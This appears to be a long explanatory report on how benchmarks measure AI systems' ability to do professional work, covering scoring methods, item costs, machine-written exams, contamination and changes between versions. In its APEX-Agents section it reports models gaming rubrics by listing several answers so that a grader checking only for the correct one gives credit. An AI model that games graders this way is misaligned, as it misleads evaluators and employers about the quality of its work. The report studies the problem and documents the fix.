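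| Criteria per item | Full passes if the model meets each 90% of the time | Full passes if it meets each 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 81% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 24 | 8% | 29% |

With ten criteria, a five-point improvement in partial credit raises the full-pass rate by 25 points. Someone who tracks only full passes might think the model had suddenly learned the job. Full-pass rates are also hard to compare between benchmarks, since a model can score much lower on a benchmark just because its rubrics are longer.

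Real criteria are seldom independent, because a model that misses one crucial document may fail half the rubric. If a model produces nine perfect deliverables and one that fails every criterion, its partial-credit score and full-pass rate are both 90%. If a second model fails one of ten criteria in every deliverable, its partial-credit score is still 90% but its full-pass rate is zero. An employer would probably prefer the first model, provided that someone could spot the bad deliverable, because the second model's work would need a correction every time. Partial credit alone doesn't distinguish the two models, so benchmark makers should publish both scores.

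Estimating the full-pass rate also takes more items than estimating partial credit. In the example with ten independent criteria, a margin of ±10 points requires about 87 items for the full-pass rate and about four for partial credit. In practice, the difference is smaller because criteria tend to fail together and some items are harder than others. Still, a benchmark with 30 items per occupation could reasonably report partial credit for each occupation and the full-pass rate only for the whole set.

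## Can questions be produced without an expert for every occupation?

At 96 questions per occupation, the 541 occupations in the less manual job families would need about 52,000 questions. The experts who could write them are scarce. Patwardhan and colleagues needed at least five qualified experts for each of GDPval's 44 occupations, and they turned away more than nine in ten applicants. Other researchers have therefore begun to use language models to write the questions, make up the files, and sometimes simulate the office software.

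### What an item costs

Benchmark makers seldom publish what they pay. According to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a paper on the economics of language models, experts earned about $100 an hour for writing and checking GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A ProfBench item takes an expert 10 to 20 hours, so at that rate it would cost $1,000 to $2,000, and 52,000 items would cost at least $52 million.

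*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) estimates that GDPval's 1,320 items cost more than $500,000, or roughly $400 each. The true cost is probably much higher, because the estimate covers only experts' review time. The average GDPval task takes a professional seven hours, so making the deliverable could add another $700 per item. Recruiting experts is also a large job. Vidgen and colleagues used 256 experts to build the 480 items of APEX-Agents, fewer than two items per expert.

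Models are far cheaper than experts. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that research professional questions, Claude Opus 4.8 built 144 items for $1,611, or about $11 each, including about $2 for writing the rubrics. The total excludes the researchers' time and the cost of 576 other candidate items that the makers didn't keep. At $11 each, 52,000 items would cost less than $600,000.

### A model as examiner

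del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, tried to automate the whole process. They started with 2,058 core O*NET tasks from 123 occupations in business and finance, computing, and management. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, listed the software and materials that each task requires and judged whether a practical exam could test it remotely. The researchers kept only the tasks that a model could complete by reading and writing text, without web search, code or images. That left 149 tasks, or 7.2%.

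This low share reflects the method more than the jobs. Claude classified at least three quarters of the tasks in each of the three fields as requiring images, which seems high for office work, even under a definition that included graphs. AI systems now routinely open files and run code, so a new version could test many more tasks.

A model then writes an exam for each task in six steps, and each step builds on the ones before it. One of the tasks is to work out the taxes a client owes. The right-hand column shows what such an exam might contain:

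| Step | What the model writes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview | The purpose of the exam and its traps, for the examiner | One client's income is easy to count twice |
| 2. Instructions | The candidate's assignment | Calculate the tax that three clients owe |
| 3. Materials | Invented documents with predictable results | Wage statements, receipts and a tax table |
| 4. Submission format | The exact form of the answers | Three amounts in whole dollars |
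| 5. Answer key | The correct answers, with explanations | $4,310, $0 and $12,875 |
| 6. Scoring script | A program that marks the answers | A third of the points for each correct amount |

The exam should take at most 90 minutes, and a qualified beginner should score more than 80%. The instructions also tell the model to remove arbitrary choices, for example by supplying the account codes, so that a program can mark the exam.

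The same model checks the finished exam for missing materials, images that don't exist and made-up websites, and decides whether the exam makes sense as a whole. The scoring script also has to give the answer key at least 99%. If it doesn't, the model rewrites the key and the script, and the exam counts as invalid if it still fails after three attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a valid exam for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78%, and OpenAI's o3 for only 16%. The researchers had developed the process with Claude, which probably raised its success rate. o3 may also have checked its exams more strictly rather than written worse ones. It rejected 50% to 77% of its own exams, depending on the field, for making no sense, while Claude rejected at most 1.5% of its own in any field for that reason. The researchers inspected several of the exams o3 rejected and agreed with the rejections.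 Having o3 check Claude's exams would show whether Claude wrote better exams or just checked them less strictly.

### Wrong keys with perfect scores

The answer-key check shows only that the key and the script agree. Suppose the model reads the wrong row of the tax table and records $4,310 in the key when the correct amount is $3,870. The script compares every submission with $4,310, so the key scores 100%, a candidate with the right answer loses the points, and a test-taking model that makes the same mistake gets full marks.

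Four of the exams that o3 rejected have other faults that a perfect score for the key wouldn't reveal:

- An exam for labour relations specialists required a written summary but gave it only 4 points, so a candidate could leave it blank and still pass.
- Another exam for the same occupation marked a contract clause by its similarity to the wording in the key. A candidate could cut bereavement leave to two days, which would be illegal, and still get full marks because nearly all the other words matched.
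- An exam for fundraisers described two different answer formats, and the script would have failed anyone who used the first.
- An exam for programmers asked candidates to report whether their own tests had passed, when it was supposed to test whether they could correct a program.

del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler acknowledge that similar errors may remain in the exams that passed. Some of the scores are suspicious too. Models averaged 86% on preparing and managing budgets for distance-learning programmes but only 30% on doing the same for biomass power plants. The second job may be harder, but one of the exams could also have a faulty key. No budget manager took either exam, so we can't tell.

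### Do models do better on their own exams?

A model might find its own exams easier because it already "knows" what it considers the right answer. The researchers could test this on only 13 tasks, the ones for which all three models had produced valid exams:

| Exam written by | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.8 | 55.6 | 43.4 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 43.4 | 20.8 |
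| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 67.5 | 63.2 |

On the exams o3 wrote, o3 scored 43, Claude 26 and Gemini 21. But o3 also did best on Claude's exams, and Gemini came last on the exams it wrote itself. If we adjust for the difficulty of each writer's exams and each model's overall performance, o3 scored about 7 points higher than expected on its own exams, Gemini 3 and Claude 2. With 13 tasks, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

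The choice of writer matters much more for the level of the scores. The three models averaged 30 on o3's exams and 68 on Gemini's, although the O*NET tasks were the same. A score on a machine-written exam therefore means little on its own, and a benchmark maker would benefit from using several writers.

Across all the exams, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest median score, 79%, followed by o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 78%. These are 2025 results, and models released since then would probably do better. The reported average rose from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to 66.5% for those released in 2025. Much of this gain seems to come from the 2025 models following the required answer format more often. About a third of the 2024 models' submissions were invalid, compared with 5% of the 2025 models'. GPT-4o, for example, often explained how to do the exam instead of doing it. Assuming invalid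 submissions were scored as zero, valid ones averaged very roughly 62% for the 2024 models and 70% for the 2025 models.

### Questions from forums and chat logs

ORQA's main questions come from official documents, so their answer keys don't depend on a model's knowledge. Krishnan and colleagues also built a second set from public forums such as Stack Exchange and Metafilter. A program searches for discussions about an occupation, and GPT-4o turns each one into a multiple-choice question. The reply with the most votes becomes the correct answer, and other replies become distractors. Four filters then check, among other things, that the question is relevant and that the community largely agreed on the answer.

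This produced 1,444 questions on 758 occupations, more than six times as many occupations as the official set. The set also includes questions people ask when they run into problems at work, which may not be covered on a regulator's website. But it has only about two questions per occupation, so it is useful only for comparing models overall or across large groups of jobs.

Forum votes are a weaker basis for an answer key than an official rule. Anyone on the forum can vote, including people who have never done the job, and a clear early answer may collect more votes than a better one posted later. A distractor may also be correct. Two experienced plumbers can recommend different repairs that both work, but only one would be scored as correct.

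The jobs that are hard for models differ between the two sets. Electricians are among the easiest occupations in the official set, with many models above 90%, but the 15 models average only about 44% on the five forum questions for electricians. For sheet metal workers, GPT-5.4 and both leading Claude models score zero on the official questions, while the 15 models average about 41% on the forum questions. Each result is based on only three to five questions, so chance may explain much of the difference. The strongest models are mostly the same in both sets.

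Wan and colleagues looked for questions in 4.5 million public conversations between users and chatbots. They sorted these by O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, such as "Maintain medical records", and found at least 50 suitable requests for 143 of the activities (7%). They estimate that a full search would have raised this to 39% but cost about 300 times as much. These requests are realistic, but they come only from work that people already use AI for.

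For the other activities, Wan and colleagues had a model write the requests. Asking for them directly gave poor results, so they had GPT-5 mini play a worker being interviewed about how AI could save time, and took the requests from the interview. Another check confirmed that a worker might plausibly make each request and that the request contained all the necessary information. The requests cost less than $1,000 in total.

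Wan and colleagues then compared the models' scores on these requests with their GDPval scores in the same occupations. The rank correlation averaged 0.67, so the requests give a fair idea of which models are better, but they can't replace GDPval. They acknowledge that GDPval's public items are of higher quality, partly because they ask for finished deliverables and test whether a model can use tools.

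### Simulated workplaces

Hospitals and customs offices don't let researchers test AI models on their live systems, and building a realistic copy of each system takes a lot of programming. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to imitate the software. This simulator receives a set of rules, a list of functions and a starting situation, such as which patients are in which rooms. When the tested model calls a function, the simulator writes a reply that the real system might give.

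This method produced 382 items in 65 fields, from emergency triage to fish farming. A group of models writes the instructions, a solution and a rubric for each item. A model then attempts the item several times, with and without the solution, and the item is dropped if the unaided attempts all succeed or all fail. As in JobBench, this also removes any work that that model couldn't yet do.

In one item, a model has to certify new oxygen lines in a hospital. Claude Opus 4.6 renewed the expired permits before starting the pipe work and passed. DeepSeek V3.2 renewed them afterwards and left the oxygen valve closed.

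Simulated software is also easy to break on purpose. Hu and colleagues had the simulator leave out some data without any error message, and the average score of nine models fell from 67.5% to 53.4%. In one case, the system returned records for only 2 of a building's 15 flats. Kimi K2.5 treated the other 13 as if they were like those two and concluded that the property met its lender's requirements, when it narrowly failed them.

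The simulator can also make mistakes. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 15 models tested, at 79.6%, but it was a poor simulator. Eight models averaged 68% when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the software and 29% when GPT-5.2 did. In the triage item, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms. Claude Opus 4.6 sensibly put a patient in one of them and failed because the rubric required a different room. In another item, GPT-5.2 refused a customer's return because the 30-day limit had passed. Hu and colleagues count this as a simulator error because the item didn't include that check, though a returns clerk might well have refused too.

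When Qwen 3.5 Plus replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, 24 of 28 pairs of models (85.7%) stayed in the same order, compared with about 14 expected by chance. This is good evidence that a capable simulator doesn't distort the ranking much. But both simulators used the same items and rubrics, so the agreement doesn't show whether a triage nurse would recognise the work as realistic.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matches O*NET tasks to publicly available software tools that AI models can use. A model then writes a workplace request that needs those tools, along with an answer key that lists the correct function calls. This method produced almost 5,000 scenarios for nine occupations, but they are based on only 130 O*NET tasks, so many must be similar.

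They also made versions in which the user leaves out important details. In one, a recruiter wants to fill a senior post quickly but doesn't give the job title, the interview time or the hiring manager. The scenario's record contains the missing details, so a model judge can check whether the tested model asks for them. Most often, the tested model asked for some and missed others. Few benchmarks test this skill, and with automation, testing it takes little effort.

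In this study, Kimi K2.5 wrote the scenarios, played the software and the user, and took the test. It made about 60% of the required function calls correctly. Any mistakes it makes about office work could affect every part of the test, so the 60% is hard to interpret until other models have taken some of these roles.

### What experts catch

One of the published scenarios shows what can go wrong. A human resources specialist has to arrange a "mandatory Python skills assessment" for a software engineer, who must use a day of training leave and has from nine to five to answer a single question. The request fits the available tools and a program can check every step, but a human resources specialist would probably ask why anyone would test a programmer this way.

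Models are also poor at detecting gaps in their information. If a rule changed last year and a model has only the old version, it will write the old rule into the question and the answer key, and a checking model with similar training may well approve both. An expert is more likely to know about the change, though experts also make mistakes.

These errors matter much less for ranking models, provided they affect all the models about equally, than for judging whether a system is good enough for a job. If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect system scores about 90%, and an employer might conclude that it gets a tenth of its work wrong.

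There are also strong arguments for generating questions automatically. Automation makes it possible to cover small occupations for which no benchmark maker would pay experts, and to replace old questions whenever a rule or a tool changes. A rough test of court clerks' work is more useful than no test, as long as its makers say how rough it is.

### Dividing the work

Experts can check an item much faster than they can write one. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected examples of O*NET tasks that models could at least partly do as text. Workers with experience of the job judged whether each example was realistic and typical, and the researchers kept only the examples that passed. This left 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The workers also rated the models' responses by whether a manager would accept them, so the examples didn't need an answer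 key.

For JobBench, Li and colleagues recruited workers through two online marketplaces to improve the instructions and remove bad rubric criteria. One marketplace supplied an average of 26.5 people per occupation. Finding practitioners doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, at least for those 35 occupations.

*OfficeTown* (2026) had 71 experts review tasks and rubrics separately. They looked for unrealistic tasks, leaked answers and valid solutions that the rubric would reject. The final benchmark has expert feedback on 394 of its 406 tasks, but tasks and rubrics were adapted afterwards without another human review. An expert may therefore have approved a different version of a task from the one given to models.

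For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), more than 50 professionals wrote tasks from their own jobs and supplied real files. A model then checked each draft against a list of requirements, and two other people reviewed it. This is a good way to get realistic tasks, but it produced only 120.

Reviewing every item becomes expensive when models write thousands of them. *WorkGenesis* (2026) describes 20,000 machine-written tasks for 65 occupations. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each one would take 5,000 hours and cost $500,000 at $100 an hour. Some tasks would need more than 15 minutes, such as one for mechanical engineers that comes with 12 files and a 42-item rubric.

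A cheaper option is to review a random sample. Suppose a model has written 96 short questions for an occupation. A practitioner answers 30 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the answer key, then investigates every disagreement with it. If none of the 30 is faulty, the makers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all 96 are. At ten minutes per question, this takes five hours and costs $500. For all 541 occupations, the review would cost about $270,000, compared with $52 million for expert-written deliverables, though short questions test much less.

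If the practitioner finds faults, the makers can look for the same faults in the other questions. Vidgen and colleagues did this after independent experts attempted a fifth of the APEX-Agents items. The experts took 1.37 hours per item on average, so at $100 an hour their work would have cost about $13,000.

The sample should include questions that models appear to answer correctly, as well as those they fail. If the model that wrote a question and the models that answer it make the same mistake, the question looks easy and nobody has a reason to check it.

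## How does a benchmark stay useful as models improve?

Benchmarks lose their value mainly through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when its test items or their answers are in a model's training data, so that the model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out.

Saturation is easy to see on a leaderboard. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which collects scores on many tests, lists five models that solved every problem in AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems. On MMLU-Pro, the top five models score between 91.3% and 93.4%. The test has 12,032 questions, so a two-point gap is too large to be luck, but errors in the answer key could explain it.

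Balepur and colleagues estimated that 22% of the questions have more than one correct answer. If so, a model that knew everything and picked at random between two correct options would score about 89%. The leading models score higher. The estimate may be too high, the marked option may usually be the better one, or the models may have learned part of the answer key. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 from its main index and added a test based on GDPval.

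A low first score doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, in which AI systems have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, every leading model scored below 1%. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September 2026, and 99.9% with an adapter specific to OpenAI's models.

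Contamination is harder to detect because companies seldom publish their training data. One sign is a much lower score on newer material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falls from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

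A company can also raise its model's score without any leak. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval score would improve, and it did. Such training may make a model better at office work in general, or only at producing the kind of deliverable that GDPval's graders like.

### GDPval since 2025

When OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, the best model's deliverables won or tied against the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. The expert's won in the other 52.4%. GPT-5.4, a leading model in March 2026, won or tied in 83.0%. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra include Agents' Last Exam but not GDPval.

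As models improve, comparing each one with a fixed human deliverable separates them less well. If one model beats the human 90% of the time and another 93%, their scores differ by only three points, but the second model would probably win about 60% of direct comparisons with the first.

Artificial Analysis therefore compares models with each other on GDPval's 220 public items. Judge models choose the better of two deliverables, and a program converts the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model's expected share of wins against an opponent is

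expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

where d is the model's rating minus the opponent's. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gives the ratings for March, and a later copy those for June. The latest are in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

| Date | Version | Leading model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | 1 | GPT-5.2 | 1428 |
| March 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.4 | 1667 |
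| June 2026 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 |
| November 2026 | 2.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 |

The lower rating in November doesn't mean that models got worse. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model would change nothing, and the scale needs a fixed reference point. The second version used human professionals' work as that point, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Version 2.1 instead sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, an anchor that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes as frozen.

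Even direct comparison now hardly separates the best models on these items. On the current scale, Claude Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with the anchor, but only 51% with Muse Wonder Full, which is in second place. The two models are nine points apart, and each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points.

Replacing the human baseline also makes scores harder to interpret. An employer could understand "as good as an expert's work in half of the comparisons", but a rating of 1866 doesn't show whether a client would accept the work. A benchmark maker could keep a few human deliverables in the comparisons and replace them with better ones when most models beat them. For example, several experts could revise the original memo together. This would cost more, but the benchmark would still compare models' work with professionals' work.

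Mercor scores GDPval in a third way. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that a model judge marks 213 of the public items and that the score is an average, so it isn't comparable with the 47.6%. Mercor also wrote 132 new items in the style of GDPval. These are the five models with the best results on them:

| Model | Public items | New items | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | 9.5 |
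| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.5% | 70.9% | 15.6 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 87.0% | 70.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% | 17.9 |

The new items separate the models better, with the five scores spanning 7.7 points compared with 2.4 on the public items. Every model scores lower on the new items. Contamination of the public items could explain this, but so could harder new items, and Mercor doesn't say whether it matched the difficulty of the two sets. The gap varies by model, so some models may have benefited more than others from the public items, though some of the variation is probably chance. Mercor also benefits if people think the public items are no longer useful.

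The new items may not last long either. In Mercor's earlier list, the best score on them was 65.3%, 11 points lower than now.

### APEX-Agents and its change of version

APEX-Agents tests work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Vidgen and colleagues published it in January 2026, when the best model passed 24.0% of the items. AI News' *Maybe AI agents can be lawyers after all* (2026) reports the next record, which was set in February. Mercor's *Model releases* lists a later record by Gemini 3.5 Flash, before Claude Opus 5 took the lead.

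| Date | Version | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1.0, 480 items | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| February 2026 | 1.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.8% |
| Before Opus 5 | 1.0 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% |
| 8 September 2026 | 1.1, 240 items | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| November 2026 | 1.1, 240 items | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |

Mercor also showed a top score of 75.5% in September. That score may belong to a model released after the 8th, or it may be the partial-credit average that Mercor also publishes. The 84.2% is probably a full-pass rate, because its 4.3-point margin of error is about what 240 pass-or-fail items would give.

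In July, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) found that models were raising their scores on Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The rubrics checked only whether the correct answer was present, so a memo about the bakery's lease could have met the criterion by listing both the September and the December deadline. Mercor changed the benchmark for this reason, as *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* explains.

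Bennett and colleagues trained a new judge's instructions on criteria that people had marked, so that the judge would give no credit for such hedging. The new judge also wrongly fails more good answers than the simple judge did (8.0% versus 5.3%). Some older models lost more than 20% of their full passes under the new rule, even though their own instructions had warned them about it.

Mercor's experts also audited the items three times, kept 80 for each profession and added missing information to the files. For example, an old email might now mention a banker's preferred method. Bennett and colleagues say these clearer items raised scores overall. Some of the rise from 49.6% to 68.6% therefore comes from the change of version, but we can't tell how much without scores for the same models on both versions.

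The test conditions can change even when the version number doesn't. *Is Bash All You Need?* notes that a July revision gave models access to two sources of company financial data, and that Mercor's leaderboard always uses the latest software and the highest reasoning effort. Qwen4 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, a separate implementation, with 59.1%. A buyer should compare models only within one of these rankings.

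### A benchmark built to grow

Most benchmark makers publish a fixed set of items and start again when models have mastered it. Sun and colleagues instead designed Agents' Last Exam to keep growing. At its launch in June 2026, more than 250 experts had helped build over 1,000 items in its 55 fields, which are grouped into 13 industry clusters. The full pool had 1,490 items, 323 of which still needed a final check.

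Anyone with professional experience can propose an item on the project's website, and a committee of practitioners also recruits specialists. Each proposal then goes through several steps:

1. The expert uploads a past project that took days or weeks, and specifies the assignment, the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and how to score it.
2. Reviewers accept the proposal or send it back for revision, much as they would a conference paper.
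3. Engineers turn it into a program that sets up the files and software, and do a trial run.
4. A committee of experts checks the reference answer and whether the permitted margins are too strict or too loose.

Sun and colleagues also run leading AI agents on the accepted items to find out how hard they are before release.

Tasks have to be realistic, long and checkable by a program. Adding a colour filter to a video is too small a task, but moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of another race is suitable because it combines several skills. "Design a role-playing game with monsters" is unsuitable because no program could check whether the result is right. Reproducing an existing game is acceptable because a program can compare the copy with the original.

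The AI system works on a virtual computer and can't see the reference answer. Most items have a condition that the deliverable must meet before it earns any points. For example, if a model plans the path of a cutting machine, a collision gives it a score of zero. Otherwise, a program measures how accurate the finished surface would be. Sun and colleagues use no human graders. They use a model judge only when nothing else works, such as for video, and only for narrow yes-or-no questions.

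The public items come in three tiers. The middle one includes every field, and the other two contain easier and harder work. These are the launch results for the configuration with the most full passes, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software:

| Tier | Items | Full passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

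On the hardest tier, the average full-pass rate across the main systems was below 1%. The best result was 2.6%, or one item out of 38. A system that passes none of the 38 items could still have a true success rate of up to 9%. The full-pass rates therefore show that this work was very hard for the systems available in June, but they give almost no evidence of which system was best. The average scores, which give partial credit, are more useful for that.

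Scores have since risen quickly. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which uses 122 public items, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9% full passes and an average score of 77.4%. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 follow with 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra has 42.6%. Snorkel AI doesn't report scores by tier, so these results don't show how much models have improved on the hardest one.

Companies' announcements can make progress look faster than it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but this is its average score. Sun and colleagues list its full-pass rate on the same version as 34.2%. The leading system at launch passed 24.0% of items, so a reader who compared that figure with the 59.3% would overestimate the improvement.

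### Secret items

Benchmarks most often protect against contamination by keeping items secret. OpenAI published only 220 of GDPval's 1,320 items, and Sun and colleagues published only 150 of their 1,490. About every six months, some private items of Agents' Last Exam become public and replace older ones. If each new set used 150 items, the 1,017 private items that had passed every check by June would last almost three and a half years.

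Keeping items secret only partly protects a benchmark, because a company that runs its own model for a test usually receives the items, though not the answer key. Snorkel AI says that private items determine the official ranking of Agents' Last Exam, but the v1.1 scores above come from public items. APEX-Agents has little protection of this kind. Vidgen and colleagues published all 480 items with their rubrics and model answers, and Bennett and colleagues let anyone who shares their contact details download version 1.1. Mercor says on one page both that the whole dataset is open and that the full set stays private.

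The main drawback of secret items is that outsiders can't audit them. Anyone can look up the anaesthetic-gas limit in ORQA's veterinary question and find that the answer key depends on an unnamed source. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the other 1,100 GDPval items this way, and OpenAI also sells some of the models being compared. A benchmark maker could let independent practitioners inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, and publish each item after retiring it. Outsiders would then find the errors, though some only after the items were retired.

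### Newer sources

Another approach is to write items from documents published after a model's training data ends, since the model can't have memorised them. Krishnan and colleagues used this idea to check ORQA for contamination, but only three questions were new enough to test GPT-5.4 this way.

Three questions were too few to show whether a model does worse on new material, whatever the result. If GPT-5.4 were as good on new material as on ORQA as a whole, where it scored about 60%, it would still get all three questions wrong 6% of the time and all three right 22%. Krishnan and colleagues would have needed about 50 newer questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 60% to 40%. They would also have needed a different set for each model, because models' training data ends at different times.

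Even a large gap would be hard to interpret. ORQA's main test is closed-book, so a model can answer a question about last month's rule only by guessing or reasoning from older rules. It would probably score lower on newer rules even if its training data contained no ORQA questions. Contamination is harmful when a model has seen a question with its answer, but having read the rule itself is as legitimate for a model as for a nurse. Benchmark makers could separate the effects of having read the rule and having seen the question by giving the model the relevant document and asking it both old and new questions. If it still did better on the old ones, that would be more suspicious.

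A new document can also contain an old rule. A safety guide published this year might repeat the 1977 limit for anaesthetic gases, which a model would probably know from earlier guides. Someone therefore has to check when the fact itself changed. This check leaves far fewer questions, most of them about recent changes, although professionals rely mostly on rules that have been in force for years.

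New material is easier to produce for tasks that ask for a deliverable. An accountant could change the figures, dates and contracts in an invented company's files and calculate a new answer key. A memorised answer would then be wrong, but the work would be as ordinary as before. A program could write many of these variants, though automatic generation brings risks.

### Harder items

Harder items postpone saturation, but they can be less representative of ordinary work. Agents' Last Exam accepts only long projects, so it leaves out the short letters and routine corrections that take up much of an office worker's day. Its current public set includes items on pricing complex stock options and finding variants in a human genome. The set has 19 items each for computing, business and health, and two each for law and education.

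Long items are also expensive to run. One run of Claude Opus 5.5 on an earlier set of 147 items cost about $1,340. The tiers let a small research group run only the part it can afford.

Making a benchmark harder by keeping only the items that models fail also raises the share of faulty items. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 items have a wrong answer key, and that a good model solves 90% of the other 980. The model fails 98 sound items and is also marked wrong on all 20 faulty ones, because its correct answers don't match the keys. In a harder version built from these 118 items, 17% are faulty, up from 2% in the original.

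The easy items still belong in a separate set, because a model that gets 95% of routine invoices right makes ten times as many mistakes as one that gets 99.5% right.

### Linking old and new versions

When a benchmark changes, a better model can get a lower score. Benchmark makers can avoid confusion by keeping some items in both versions. In this invented example, each version has 100 items, and 40 of them are the same:

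| Items | Model A (old version) | Model B (new version) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in the old version only | 50 correct | Not tested |
| 40 in both versions | 30 correct | 36 correct |
| 60 in the new version only | Not tested | 30 correct |
| Total | 80% | 66% |

Model B's total is 14 points lower because the new version is harder. It did better on the shared items, getting 90% correct instead of 75%.

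The shared items also allow a rough estimate of the missing scores. Odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. On the shared items, B's odds are 36 ÷ 4 = 9 and A's are 30 ÷ 10 = 3, so B's are three times as high. Assume that this factor holds for the other items too:

- On the 60 new items, B's odds are 30 ÷ 30 = 1, so A's would be one third. This corresponds to 15 correct answers, and A would score 45% on the new version.
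- On the 60 old items, A's odds are 50 ÷ 10 = 5, so B's would be 15. This corresponds to about 56 correct answers, and B would score about 92% on the old version.

This is a simple form of item response theory in which all items have the same discrimination. With 40 shared items, part of B's lead could be luck. The shared items should also have the same mix of occupations as the rest. If most of them were legal, a model that had improved only in law would seem to have improved overall. They are also the oldest items in the new version, so a newer model is more likely to have seen them, and the safest ones to reuse are those that have stayed secret.

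Another way to link two versions is to run the same models on both. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the earlier set of Agents' Last Exam and 43.4% of v1.1, while GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% and 42.6%. Neither model had changed, so v1.1 is probably easier for them, unless the testers changed the settings. Removing hard items would not by itself increase the number of items a model passes, but GPT-6 Astra passed about 50 of the earlier 147 items and 52 of the later 122. Either the makers added or corrected some items, or the model did better on the second run.

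By the same odds method, Gemini 4 Carbon's 45.9% on v1.1 would correspond to roughly 37% to 41% on the earlier set. The best full-pass rate in June was 24.0%, so the improvement since then would be about 13 to 17 points instead of the 22 that the published scores suggest. This estimate is weak because it is based on only two models, but it is better than ignoring the change of version.

Revising a benchmark can also change estimates of past progress. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. After METR revised its set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The estimate of how often this length has doubled since 2024 changed from every 109 days to every 89.

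Companies eventually withdraw old models, and then nobody can run them on a new version of the benchmark. Benchmark makers should therefore save every deliverable as well as its score, so that a new judge can grade a memo from 2025 alongside one from 2027.

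## Does a high score show that a system can do the job?

A model that sets a new record on GDPval is probably better at office work than the model it overtook. But an employer who wants to give it a bookkeeper's work most needs to know how often its work would be good enough to use, and whether anyone would notice when it wasn't. Evidence on this comes from comparisons between benchmarks, projects that clients have paid for, and studies of people who work with AI systems.

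### Agreement between tests

The five models tested on both ORQA and GDPval rank in nearly the same order on each (the 0.90 rank correlation mentioned earlier). Krishnan and colleagues also compared ORQA with Artificial Analysis' ranking on GDPval's items and found a correlation of 0.92 for eleven models.

With five models and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring models. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would match this well or better, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so a mathematics test might well rank these models in a similar order. An employer usually chooses among the few best models, whose scores are close together, so a correlation calculated over strong and weak models is little help.

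Even a benchmark that ranks systems perfectly wouldn't show that any of them is competent. Suppose three systems draft usable contracts 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and score 70%, 80% and 90% on a legal benchmark. The rank correlation is 1, but a law firm that trusted the top system's 90% score would have to throw away seven of every ten contracts that system drafted.

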